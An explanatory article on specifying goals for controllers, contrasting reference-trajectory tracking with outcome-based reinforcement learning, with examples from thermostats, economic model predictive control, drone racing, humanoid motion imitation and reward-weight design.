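# Specifying goals without reference trajectories: how a system can learn a behaviour when only the outcome can be stated

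## Control with a target and control without one

A controller is a device or program that adjusts a machine so that it does what its designer wants. Most controllers work from a target. A thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature, and an autopilot keeps an aircraft on a landing path marked by a radio signal. Some tasks have no such target. Nobody can write down in advance the angle that each joint of a walking robot should have at each instant, or the moves that will win a game of chess, but anybody can recognise a robot that has crossed the room or a king in checkmate. For these tasks, a designer can give an outcome specification, which states what the system should achieve and leaves open how. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score, is a widely used way to produce behaviour from an outcome specification.

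### The feedback loop

Take an electric heater with a setpoint of 20 °C, the setpoint being the value that the controlled quantity should have. A sensor reads 17 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, which gives an error of 3 degrees, and multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain. With a gain of 0.5 kW per degree the heat comes to

$$u = K\,(T_{\text{set}} - T) = 0.5 \times (20 - 17) = 1.5\ \text{kW}.$$

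As the room warms, the sensor reads a higher temperature, the error shrinks and the heater's output falls. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each correction becomes the input to the next. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, describes the cruder household version, in which the thermostat switches the furnace on a little below the setpoint and off a little above it, so the temperature cycles around the setpoint.

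Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances that nobody predicted. In the same chapter's simplified model of a car's cruise control, a 1 per cent uphill grade slows a car with a fixed throttle setting by 5 mph. Measuring the speed and correcting the throttle cuts that loss by a factor of 101.

The proportional rule can leave a lasting error. Suppose the heated room loses 0.1 kW for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 5 °C. Heating and losses balance at 1.25 kW each when the room is at 17.5 °C, so it stays there, 2.5 °C below the target. The usual fix is to add a second term that keeps growing as long as any error remains. Both the rule and the fix depend on the error, which has a size and a sign at every moment, and for a heater the sign alone determines which way to correct.

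The target can also move. A reference trajectory gives a target value for every moment, and tracking is control that reduces the measured difference from a setpoint or a reference trajectory. In *Motion and Force Control*, Daly defines the tracking error of a robot arm's joint as $q_e(t) = q_d(t) - q(t)$, the desired angle minus the actual one, and sets the joint's speed in proportion to it. Under this rule the joint moves only once it has fallen behind, so if the path turns at 10 degrees a second and the gain is 5 per second, the joint ends up trailing the path by 2 degrees. Because the whole path has been supplied in advance, Daly can correct this by adding the path's own speed to the command, so that the joint starts to move before any error builds up.

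### Two classes of control problem

*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) divides control problems into two classes by how they define the objective. In regulation and tracking problems, the system should match a reference level or trajectory as closely as possible. In optimal control problems, it should maximise or minimise some measure of its whole behaviour, and that measure need not involve a reference. The main difficulty in tracking is stability, since a badly chosen correction can feed on itself and grow, while in optimal control it is finding the best behaviour within the constraints. Sutton and his co-authors granted that tracking had received more attention for good reasons, because it was easier to analyse and compute and gave more reliable controllers for many applications.

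They supported their case for the neglected class with examples. The designer of a two-legged robot may be unable to specify the path of each limb beforehand, but can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and not damage itself. The operator of an industrial plant typically wants the highest yield or the lowest energy use, and neither is a curve to follow. Tracking methods assume that the reference trajectory already exists. Sutton and colleagues argued that, for many problems, finding it is an important part of the work, perhaps the most important. They also doubted that a designer could generally meet such objectives by planning a path first and then tracking it.

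Like the biped, a board game has no reference trajectory. The rules of chess define a win exactly, but the winning moves depend on replies the opponent has not yet made.

The division is less sharp than it looks, because any tracking problem can be rewritten as an optimisation problem. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), use the example of a brick of unit mass on a frictionless surface, pushed by a force of at most one unit. The task is to bring the brick to rest at a marked point. One possible cost is a penalty at every instant that grows with the brick's distance from the mark and with its speed, which restates a setpoint as a cost. Another is the total time taken. The fastest solution is to push towards the mark with full force and then, at a critical moment, brake with full force. If a 1 kg brick starts at rest one metre away and the force limit is 1 newton, the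 switch comes after one second, at the halfway point, and the brick arrives after two seconds. The designer specified neither the switching time nor the arrival time. Both come from solving the optimisation problem, which yields no path until someone has solved it.

Tedrake, who describes reinforcement learning as the machine learning name for optimal control, reports that methods based on optimisation, and now on machine learning, have since come to dominate the development of state-of-the-art robot controllers. The argument about the biped has hardly changed, though. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still presents reinforcement learning as an alternative to hand-designing joint motions, the timing of foot contacts and the path of the robot's centre of mass.

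### Feedback that corrects and feedback that scores

Without a reference trajectory there is no tracking error, so a learning system needs some other signal. In *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, Barto (2003) distinguishes feedback that guides a movement while it is happening, as in the heater's loop, from feedback used to improve the next movement, which he calls learning feedback.

A tennis coach who moves a pupil's arm into the right position provides what Barto calls a standard of correctness, which the pupil can compare with her own movement to reduce the difference. Supervised learning works this way, training a system on examples paired with the right answers. A coach who only calls out "seven out of ten" evaluates the stroke without showing the pupil what a better one would look like. Reinforcement learning uses this kind of evaluative feedback, which can also come without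 a coach, as when a basketball player hears the ball swish through the hoop.

Barto's diagram adds a critic to an ordinary control loop. The critic receives the control signals and their effects, and outputs a number that is higher for better behaviour. It must also receive the command given to the controller, because a step to the left may be excellent or useless depending on where the robot was supposed to go.

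Such a number does not show which way to change the behaviour. The heater's error of 3 degrees shows that more heat is needed, but a score of 0.7 for a stride does not show whether the stride was too long or too short, or whether a higher score was possible. The system can find out only by trying something different and comparing the scores, which is why Barto makes variability in the controller's behaviour a condition for this kind of learning.

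Having a target does not always help, either. Barto describes a simulated arm whose controller outputs six numbers, which together shape the torques at the joints over the course of a reach. The designer knows where the hand should end up and can measure how far it missed. But the miss is a distance in space, not an error in the torque parameters, so the designer cannot tell from it alone which of the six numbers to change or in which direction. This is known as the distal error problem. One solution is a model of the arm that translates errors of the hand into errors of the controller's output. The other is to score each finished reach, giving 1 if the hand stops at the target and less the further away it ends or the faster it passes.

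The distinction therefore depends on whether a standard of correctness exists for the controller's output. A walking robot may well have a setpoint for its speed but has none for its knees. A score is easier to obtain, but Barto does not present it as the better kind of feedback where both are available. A learner that has only a score learns less from each attempt, so it usually needs more attempts. Barto thinks that people and animals learning to move probably use several kinds of feedback together.

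### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

The state $s_t$ is the information on which the decision at step $t$ rests. Ideally it contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In chess this means the position of the pieces and whose turn it is, plus a few facts that the board does not show, such as whether a player may still castle. For a walking humanoid, *GaitSpan* (2026) uses

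$$s_t = (\omega_t,\ g_t,\ v_t,\ q_t,\ \dot q_t,\ a_{t-1},\ \sin\varphi_t,\ \cos\varphi_t).$$

These are the speed at which the robot's body is turning, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the commanded velocity, the joint angles, the joint speeds, the previous action, and a clock signal that repeats with the gait. (The clock signal is a slight hint about the path, since it builds in the rhythm of walking.) Together they form an observation that stands in for the state but leaves out other things that affect the next step, such as how slippery the floor is.

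The action $a_t$ is what the system does at that step. In chess it is one legal move. For humanoids it is commonly a set of target angles for the joints, for example as offsets from a default pose:

$$q^{\text{target}}_t = q^{\text{default}} + a_t.$$

A low-level loop then converts the difference between the target and actual angles into a torque, much as the heater's controller converts a temperature difference into heating power. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), the robot has 29 such joints and receives new targets 50 times a second. The robot therefore still follows setpoints, 1,450 of them every second, but no person wrote them.

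What produces them is the policy, the rule that picks an action from what the system observes:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t).$$

The policy is usually a neural network, and the system learns by changing it. Many policies give each possible action a probability and draw one at random, which provides the variety of actions that scoring requires.

The reward is the number that the system receives at each step. In general it can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows:

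$$r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

A simple reward for walking is the distance the robot moved forward during the step. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and every move before the end.

A high reward now can lead to a low one later, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step up to the last step $T$:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T.$$

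A game of chess ends, and its return is simply the result. A robot that is meant to keep walking has no last step, and the sum could grow without limit. Discounting deals with this by multiplying each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The choice of $\gamma$ determines how much weight later rewards receive. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps a second, a reward that comes one second later counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds later for less than 1 per cent. Discounting can also change the goal slightly. In chess, it would make a quick win worth more than a slow one, although all wins count the same under the rules.

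The value function gives the return that the system can expect from a state $s$ if it follows the policy $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right].$$

If a player goes on to win 60 per cent of games from some chess position, draw 20 per cent and lose 20 per cent, the undiscounted value of that position is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. In practice nobody knows the exact expectation, and "value" usually refers to a learned estimate of it. Sutton and colleagues worked with a related quantity, the value of each state-action pair, which they estimated with Q-learning. Reward and value can differ sharply. A robot toppling forward covers ground quickly and earns a good reward at that step, but the state has a low value because the robot is about to hit the floor.

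Finally, rewards differ in how often they come. A sparse reward arrives only at success or failure, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lists the typical occasions: reaching a goal state, solving a problem, winning or losing a game. A dense reward arrives at nearly every step. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, turn this into a ratio. They count all the transitions that a task allows from one state to another, and then those whose reward exceeds the ordinary base reward, which is typically zero. The density is

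$$D = \frac{\text{transitions with more than the base reward}}{\text{all transitions}},$$

and a reward is sparse when $D$ is above zero but far below one. In one of their small examples 3 transitions out of 101 lead to the goal and earn a reward, so $D$ is about 0.03. They set no threshold, and they warn against reading the ratio as a measure of how hard a task is.

In chess, the reward is sparse if it depends only on the result. The walking robot's reward can be dense or sparse. It is dense if the robot is rewarded for each centimetre of forward movement. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the far wall, it may make 1,000 decisions in a 20-second crossing and receive a single number at the end, with no indication of which decisions helped.

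## Deciding whether to construct a target path

One number after 1,000 decisions is very little to learn from, so a designer has good reason to ask whether somebody could construct a target path. A reference trajectory for the walking robot's 29 joints would give it 29 signed errors at every step, or 29,000 over the same 20-second crossing. But producing the path takes work, and the path may not fit if the floor, the robot or the starting position differs from what its maker assumed.

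### What a setpoint supplies

Besides providing errors, a reference trajectory describes the wanted motion completely. A list of joint angles over time specifies how high the feet rise, what the arms do and how long the motion takes. If the goal is only to cross the room, a robot can meet it by crawling, hopping or diving.

A setpoint also makes faults easier to notice. If a room stays at 14 °C for an hour with the heater set to 20 °C, anyone can tell that something is wrong, even without knowing the cause. A score is harder to use this way because nobody knows what its value should be. When a walking robot's score drops by a tenth, the robot may have a worn motor, or it may be doing as well as any robot could on that floor. In chess, a designer who watches only the result doesn't learn of a problem until the game is over.

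Another consideration is the proof of stability. Here, a controlled system is stable if it returns to its setpoint after a disturbance and stays there. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller give the standard stability argument for model predictive control in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. At each step, the controller uses a model to find the short sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost, applies only the first input, measures the result and plans again. In a tracking problem, the cost of a step is zero at the setpoint and grows with the distance from it.

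Suppose that the best plan ends at the setpoint and costs 10, of which the first step accounts for 4. One step later, the controller could carry on with the old plan and add a step of staying at the setpoint, which costs nothing. That would cost 6, so the new best plan costs 6 or less. In general,

$$V_{t+1} \le V_t - \ell(x_t, u_t),$$

where $V_t$ is the cost of the best plan at step $t$ and $\ell(x_t, u_t)$ is the cost of the step just taken, from state $x_t$ with input $u_t$. As long as the system is away from the setpoint, $V$ keeps falling. It cannot fall below zero, so the system must approach the setpoint. Engineers call a quantity with this property a Lyapunov function. The argument assumes an exact model, and it needs a place where the cost is zero and lower than anywhere else. In a tracking problem, the setpoint is that place.

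### The distal error problem

An error is directly usable only if it is an error in the quantity that the controller sets. The simulated arm's error in the previous section is not directly usable, because it is the distance by which the hand misses, and the controller sets torque parameters.

Suppose that raising parameter $a$ by one unit moves the hand's stopping point 2 cm to the right, and raising $b$ by one unit moves it 1 cm to the left. If the hand stops 4 cm too far to the right, the controller can lower $a$ by 2 units, raise $b$ by 4, or combine smaller changes to both. Without these two rates, the controller cannot calculate a correction from the 4 cm error.

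A system can use its own movements to learn a model of how its parameters affect where the hand ends up, since each movement pairs a set of parameters with a final hand position. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a model. In the experiment that Barto reports, the controller added random variation to its six outputs. The learning rule then shifted the outputs towards the values just tried if the score was good, and away from them if it was bad. After a few thousand reaches, the arm moved reasonably accurately, including between points it had not practised. Learning from a score is usually slower, but Barto sees an advantage in it when the process is so complicated that the right actions are easier to learn than a model of their effects.

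For the walking robot, the choice of coordinates matters as much as whether there is a path at all. If the path is only a line on the floor for the torso to follow, the distal error problem remains. Specifying a path for every joint removes most of the problem, because each joint then has its own error, but such a path is far harder to write.

### Setpoints that serve a further aim

Somebody also has to choose the target. A householder who wants 20 °C can ask for it, but the owner of a chemical plant wants profit and cares about a reactor's temperature only as a means to it. Faulwasser and colleagues quote a 1980 paper by Morari and co-workers, who wrote that the designer's main objective is to "translate the economic objective into process control objectives". Rawlings's *Economic Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes the usual industrial arrangement, in which an upper layer of software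 computes the most profitable steady state and passes it as setpoints to a lower layer, which tracks them.

One drawback on Rawlings's list is that the two layers use inconsistent models of the same plant. This is less harmful than it might seem, because a lower layer with the growing error term from the heater example still reaches any setpoint that the plant can hold. A more serious drawback is that the lower layer does not take prices into account. A standard tracking cost is the same 2 degrees above the setpoint as 2 degrees below, even if the plant earns extra money on one side and loses it on the other. The profitable behaviour may be to correct deviations quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, which standard tracking does not do.

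Economic model predictive control optimises an economic goal directly instead of translating it into a target path. The controller still plans and replans, but the cost of each step is an economic quantity, such as the energy bill or the profit with its sign reversed. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (Müller, 2019) allows the cost to be any continuous function, which need not have its minimum at a setpoint or along a trajectory.

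Rawlings compares the two approaches on a simulated building with two chillers, a storage tank and an electricity price that changes over the day. The cheapest repeating schedule cools the building before the expensive hours and costs 127.79 a day. When both controllers start away from that schedule, the one that tracks it incurs a cost of 167.43, while the economic controller incurs 161.51, about 3.5 per cent less.

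Rawlings also reports that economic optimisation, in operation at Stanford University's heating and cooling plant since December 2015, saved 10 to 15 per cent of operating costs compared with the best team of trained operators. This figure does not show how it compares with a tracking controller. Such installations also still use setpoints. In the design that Rawlings shows for large sites, the upper levels compute temperature setpoints and simple feedback loops follow them.

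In some plants even the best setpoint is a poor target. Faulwasser and colleagues consider a reactor that turns a raw material into a desired product and a waste product. At its best steady state, the average amount of product is 0.0846 in the model's units. Running the reactor through a repeating cycle of about 11.4 time units raises the average to 0.0954, an increase of nearly 13 per cent. An economic controller for this reactor never settles into a steady state, even though the designer has required every plan to end at the best one.

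### What happens to the stability proof

The reactor also shows where the earlier proof breaks. In a tracking problem, the extra step at the setpoint costs nothing and every other step costs something. In an economic problem, a step at the best steady state $(x_s, u_s)$ has some cost $\ell(x_s, u_s)$, and steps elsewhere may be cheaper, at least for a while. The inequality becomes

$$V_{t+1} \le V_t - \ell(x_t, u_t) + \ell(x_s, u_s),$$

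so $V$ can rise as well as fall and is no longer a Lyapunov function. A weaker guarantee survives. As Rawlings shows, if every plan must end at the best steady state, the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of staying there. This is a promise about money only. The plant may cycle for ever, and the optimiser may push it out of a steady state in which it would otherwise have remained.

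To recover the proof, control theorists add an assumption called dissipativity. It requires a function $\lambda$ of the state, which one can picture as the contents of a store, such that

$$\lambda(x_{t+1}) - \lambda(x_t) \le \ell(x_t, u_t) - \ell(x_s, u_s).$$

Suppose a plant normally earns 5 an hour but earns 8 in one particular hour. The cost is then −8 instead of −5, the right-hand side is −3, and the store must shrink by at least 3. The plant can make extra profit only by running down the store, which will eventually be empty, as when it sells off its stock of a half-finished product. Under this assumption, no way of running the plant earns more in the long run than the best steady state.

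The store also gives a new cost:

$$\tilde\ell(x_t, u_t) = \ell(x_t, u_t) - \ell(x_s, u_s) + \lambda(x_t) - \lambda(x_{t+1}).$$

In the hour that earned 8, the loss of at least 3 from the store offsets the extra 3 in profit, so the new cost is zero or more. Over a whole plan, the $\lambda$ terms cancel except at the two ends. The starting state is given and the end state is required, so the same plan is best under both the old and new costs. With a slightly stricter version of the assumption, the new cost is zero at the best steady state and positive everywhere else, like a tracking cost, so the original proof still holds.

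*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes that stable economic problems can be rewritten as tracking problems by changing the cost function. The proof works by finding a setpoint within the economic objective. When there is no such setpoint, as in the cycling reactor, the plant's owner has to choose between steadiness and output. In Faulwasser and colleagues' example, adding a penalty for departing from the steady input made the controller settle at the best steady state, but without the extra product. Many operators would accept that loss because, as Rawlings notes, their equipment was not made for strongly unsteady operation.

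The theory now also covers repeating cycles, using a similar inequality with the cycle's average cost in place of the steady state's. But Müller described the results beyond steady states as much less complete. Recent work still relies on the same kind of assumption, including *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026), which proves convergence to a set of best steady states.

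Standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability, as Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*. Their method provides a guarantee by using a region instead of a path. The region is a control invariant set, meaning a set of states from which some permitted input can always keep the system inside the set. During training, the policy earns a higher reward for staying inside, and practice always starts there. During operation, a supervising program predicts the next state and corrects any action that would take the system outside. This guarantees that the system stays in the region, but not that it performs well there. The method requires a process model and the set itself, which is hard to construct, but the designer does not have to specify where in the region the system should go. Bo and colleagues tested the method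 on a simulated chemical reactor.

### A direct comparison: drone racing

Economic control still plans with a model. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of what happens when a learner optimises the task itself. It compares three controllers for flying a four-rotor drone through a series of gates, in order, in the shortest time.

In trajectory tracking, an optimiser spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, with a position and speed for every moment, and a model predictive controller then follows it. Contouring control relaxes the timetable. It follows a path in space but works out the timing during the flight, rewarding progress along the path and penalising distance from it. The reinforcement learning policy had no path. Its reward at each step $k$ was

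$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The reward is therefore the distance gained towards the gate, minus a small penalty for spinning. A collision cost 10 points and finishing the race earned 10.

All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone, the nominal model, for planning or training. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model from 50 random starting positions, in a more realistic simulation with better aerodynamics, and on a real racing drone. Even the nominal test included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag.

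| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44% success, 4.92 s a lap | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

On the nominal model, tracking was the fastest method when it worked. But the fastest flight uses all the available thrust throughout, so a drone that falls behind has no power left to catch up, and a small deviation can end in a crash. The real drone crashed immediately after launch under trajectory tracking.

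These results could be due to the learning algorithm or the objective, so Song and colleagues tested the two separately. They first gave reinforcement learning the same tracking objective as the model predictive controller. The learner followed the trajectory less accurately than the controller on both the nominal and realistic models, so it was not the better optimiser. Both methods did worse on the realistic model.

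Song and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to track the fastest trajectory and another to make progress towards the next gate. They left out domain randomisation, which varies the simulated drone during training, so that it could not explain any difference between the policies. Both policies flew well on the nominal model. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate with low lap times.

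The learned value functions suggest why. Under the tracking objective, a state has a high value if it is close to the drone's scheduled position, even if the drone can no longer reach that position safely. Under the progress objective, states near the edge of a gate have a low value, and the drone flies closer to the centre. Tracking error measures distance from the plan, which may be impossible to carry out if the drone does not behave like the model.

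Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it optimised a better objective. Their evidence is strong for drone racing, but it comes from a single task at the physical limit. In earlier research, tracking succeeded on every flight of a real drone, with laps of 6.12 seconds, when the planner used less thrust than the drone could deliver. Contouring control achieved 5.8 seconds after careful tuning by an expert. The learned policy took 5.35 seconds, about 13 per cent less than the tracker, which matters in a race but might not matter for parcel delivery. At the physical limit, the reference trajectory was fragile because the planner had left no margin, and a designer can add one.

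The policy's objective was progress towards the next gate, not the outcome itself, which is lap time. Progress is a dense stand-in for lap time, and it works because the gates mark out the course. All the real flights also relied on an external motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

A policy trained in this way completed all 15 of its test laps on a more powerful drone and reached 108 km/h. Another policy, trained for ten minutes on a workstation, beat three professional pilots, including a former league champion, although it had the advantages of the motion-capture system and faster reactions.

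### Human recordings as reference trajectories

Reference trajectories are falling out of use in drone racing, but in 2025 and 2026 many research groups trained humanoid robots to follow recorded human movements. Nobody can write down the limb movements of a good walk, which was the old argument for leaving the path open, but a camera can record them.

The method is called motion tracking. Software first converts a person's recorded poses into joint angles for the robot, which has different proportions. The result is a reference trajectory, but it does not contain the motor commands that would keep a robot upright while following it. Reinforcement learning has to find those, and the tracking error supplies the reward. In Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Humanoid-GPT*, the part of the reward that concerns position is

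$$R_{\text{pos}} = \sum_k w_k\, e^{-\alpha \|e_k\|},$$

where $e_k$ is the distance of a body part, such as a foot or the pelvis, from its place in the recording, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the distance grows. Similar terms cover rotation and speed. The reward is dense and it describes the whole motion, which is why *MoViC* (2026) presents tracking as an effective way to natural, human-like movement of the whole body.

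Qi and colleagues report that trackers which perform agile motions well often fail on motions outside their training recordings. They attribute this to small training sets, typically about 7 million recorded poses, so they collected 2 billion. They sorted the recordings into about 300 groups and trained an expert policy on each by reinforcement learning. They then trained a single large network to reproduce the experts' outputs. Ordinary supervised learning was enough for this stage because the experts provided a target output for every joint. On motions not seen in training, the largest version succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for a small network trained on 2 million poses.

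Other trackers generalise across bodies. *MimicAll* (2026) trained one policy on 4,096 variants of 16 humanoid families. On a set of walking styles, the policy followed the reference for thirty seconds in 98.3 per cent of trials on bodies like those used in training, and in 93.5 per cent on more unusual variants from the same families.

This progress concerns new references and new bodies, not new situations. Qi and colleagues' tracker still needs a reference pose at every step, and they had removed recordings of people sitting on chairs, climbing stairs or swimming because the robot trains on an empty floor. The results from *MimicAll* also follow further training on motions without obstacles. A recording of a person walking across a room does not show a table that someone later moved into the way.

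In *OneSteer* (2026), a robot following its reference hits a bar 1.1 metres above the floor. The robot passes under the bar, using the same network and weights, when the controller also receives an objective based on the distance to obstacles, measured by the robot's laser scanner. The reference contained no information about the bar, so a second objective had to supply it.

*PRIOR* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) combines the two objectives in the reward. It blends recorded walking cycles to match the commanded speed, so a speed halfway between two recordings gives the average of their joint angles. The robot receives a modest reward for staying near this reference, while other terms penalise stumbling or stepping on an edge. Because the reference is only a preference, the robot can depart from it where the terrain requires a different step. In simulation, the complete system crossed all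 of its test terrain, which included stairs, boxes and gaps.

### References in training only

Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, go further and remove the reference after training. Their robot, a 1.2-metre humanoid with 29 joints, learned to walk up to a box and jump or climb onto it, and to climb down. The policy observes the robot's own state and the position and direction it should end up in, but never the reference recording.

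Training alternates between two tasks. In the imitation task, the robot starts in a pose from the recording and earns rewards for following the recording closely. In the goal task, it starts in varied places with random goals. Its reward depends on its distance from the goal and whether it arrives, along with general terms for moving smoothly and not falling. At first all the practice is imitation, and a simulated external force helps hold the robot in position. As the robot gets better at tracking the recording, the force fades and imitation falls to half of the practice. Each skill needs one recording, which Wang and colleagues made with an ordinary phone.

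They compared the result with a policy that tracks the recording directly, one that learned from carefully designed task rewards alone, and a version of their own policy trained without the goal task. The table gives success rates in simulation, first from the usual starting position and then from a shifted one. For the two skills that begin with a walk, the shift was up to 2 metres forwards or backwards, 1 metre sideways and 45 degrees of turn. The shift was much smaller for climbing down.

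| Skill and start | Tracking | Task rewards only | Imitation and goals | Imitation without goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump up, usual | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Climb up, usual | 92% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Climb down, usual | 90% | 91% | 100% | 91% |
| Jump up, shifted | 17% | 54% | 62% | 27% |
| Climb up, shifted | 57% | 53% | 76% | 53% |
| Climb down, shifted | 90% | 91% | 98% | 70% |

The tracker's failures resemble those of the racing drone. If the robot starts closer to the box than the person in the recording did, it is ahead of its reference, so it often jumps backwards to rejoin the reference and loses its balance. The policy with both kinds of training skips the walk and goes straight to the jump.

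The improvement came from practising towards goals from many different positions, not from hiding the reference from the policy. The policy in the last column never observed the reference either, and its success from shifted starts was no better overall than the tracker's.

Imitation was just as necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed it and kept only the simple goal reward, the robot rushed at the box and never got onto it, although it could still get down. The policy in the "task rewards only" column did get onto the box, but its designers had given it much more elaborate rewards, and its movements were hasty and uncoordinated. Using one phone video therefore saved much of the work of designing the reward. The order of training also mattered. When both tasks were mixed from the start, the robot learned to walk but again failed every jump and climb onto the box.

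The method reproduces the recorded motion less closely than the tracker does. In jumps from the usual start, its joint-angle error was 2.26, against 1.60 for the tracker. It also still failed in 38 per cent of trials of the shifted jump. Each skill in the table has its own policy. The real robot performed all three skills from varied starting positions, but those runs relied on motion capture, and Wang and colleagues give no success rates for them.

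### When a target path is worth its cost

A target path makes the most sense when following the path is itself the goal. A householder wants the room to stay at 20 °C, and a choreographer wants a particular dance. In these cases, tracking error measures what the person cares about, so reducing it sacrifices little.

A path that only serves a further aim needs to remain a good path when conditions change. Many industrial plants meet this requirement. If a plant is most profitable when run steadily, an economic controller would settle at the same setpoint as a tracking controller, so tracking loses money only on the way there. In return, the operator gets an alarm and, if the model is accurate enough, a proof of stability. That may well be worth a few per cent of profit if the plant's failure could injure people. A path is also easier to justify when the machine has power to spare, as the slower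 drones did.

Optimising the outcome, or a close proxy for it, becomes more attractive as that spare capacity disappears, and when the right action depends on events that no planner can foresee. It also requires a setting where failures do little damage. Song and colleagues' policies crashed in simulation, and the simulator was close enough to reality for the result to carry over. Without such a simulator, the larger number of attempts needed to learn from a score can rule the method out.

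The walking robot falls between these cases. Designers can train it with reward terms alone, but recordings of people walking are plentiful and capture many details that are tedious to write into a reward. Wang and colleagues' results support using such recordings to teach the movement, then having the robot practise reaching goals from many starting positions, at least for skills where the way a person moves suits the robot's body.

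Chess also has millions of recorded games, but a won game can serve as a reference trajectory only while the new opponent makes the same replies as the old one. After the first different reply, the remaining moves may be useless or even illegal.

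## Writing the outcome as a score

A designer who doesn't specify a target path still has to give the learning system something to improve. In chess, the rules define checkmate and every kind of draw exactly, so the designer only has to assign a number to each result. For the walking robot, Sutton and colleagues list the aims (move forward, keep balance, do no damage) but don't say how many metres of progress would make up for a fall. The designer has to decide this, because a learner that compares behaviours by score needs a single number for each behaviour.

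### Four choices

The designer first has to decide what counts as success. "Cross the room" could mean that the robot's torso passes a line or that both feet do, and the designer must also decide whether it counts if the robot falls over the line. This requires a quantity that a sensor or simulator can measure, and usually a threshold. Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, counted a simulated arm as being at its goal when the hand was within 0.2 units of it.

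A score also depends on when the outcome is measured. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a small goal language for industrial users with five verbs: reach, drive, avoid, minimise and maximise. "Reach" means getting into a target range as quickly as possible, and "drive" means getting there and then staying there as much as possible. A robot that lunges at the far wall and topples backwards has reached the wall, but it would score lower under "drive" because of the time it spends on the floor.

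Discounting also makes earlier success worth more, sometimes by more than the designer intends. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for touching the far wall, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A careful walk that always arrives at step 1,000 is worth $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A reckless run that arrives at step 500 but falls half the time is worth $0.5 \times 0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0033, which is 76 times as much. A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse the order in this example, but no translation of "reach the target with the highest probability" into discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every environment, according to a 2022 proof by Alur and co-workers cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026).

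The designer must also decide what must never happen. For example, the designer may want to rule out falls down a staircase rather than trade them off against speed. A constraint rules them out by limiting a quantity, whereas a penalty only subtracts from the score, so a higher speed could still make up for a fall.

The remaining quantities have to be weighed against each other, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. The weights are hard to choose because people rarely put numbers on how much each quantity matters. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Littman and co-authors, who found it challenging to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

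### Three gaits and two weights

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that a robot can do only three things in a trial, and that the designer scores each trial by

$$\text{score} = \text{metres} - a \times \text{energy in kJ} - b \times \text{falls}.$$

If the robot walks, it covers 10 metres, uses 2 kJ and doesn't fall. If it dives forward, it covers 2 metres, uses 0.2 kJ and falls. If it stands still, it covers no distance, but its motors use 0.5 kJ to hold it up.

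| Behaviour | $a=1$, $b=1$ | $a=6$, $b=1$ | $a=8$, $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 10 − 2 − 0 = **8** | 10 − 12 − 0 = −2 | 10 − 16 − 0 = −6 |
| Diving | 2 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.8 | 2 − 1.2 − 1 = **−0.2** | 2 − 1.6 − 5 = −4.6 |
| Standing | 0 − 0.5 − 0 = −0.5 | 0 − 3 − 0 = −3 | 0 − 4 − 0 = **−4** |

All three formulas reward progress and penalise energy use and falls, yet a different behaviour scores highest under each. A learner that dives under the second formula has found the highest-scoring behaviour available, so a better learning algorithm would only find the dive sooner.

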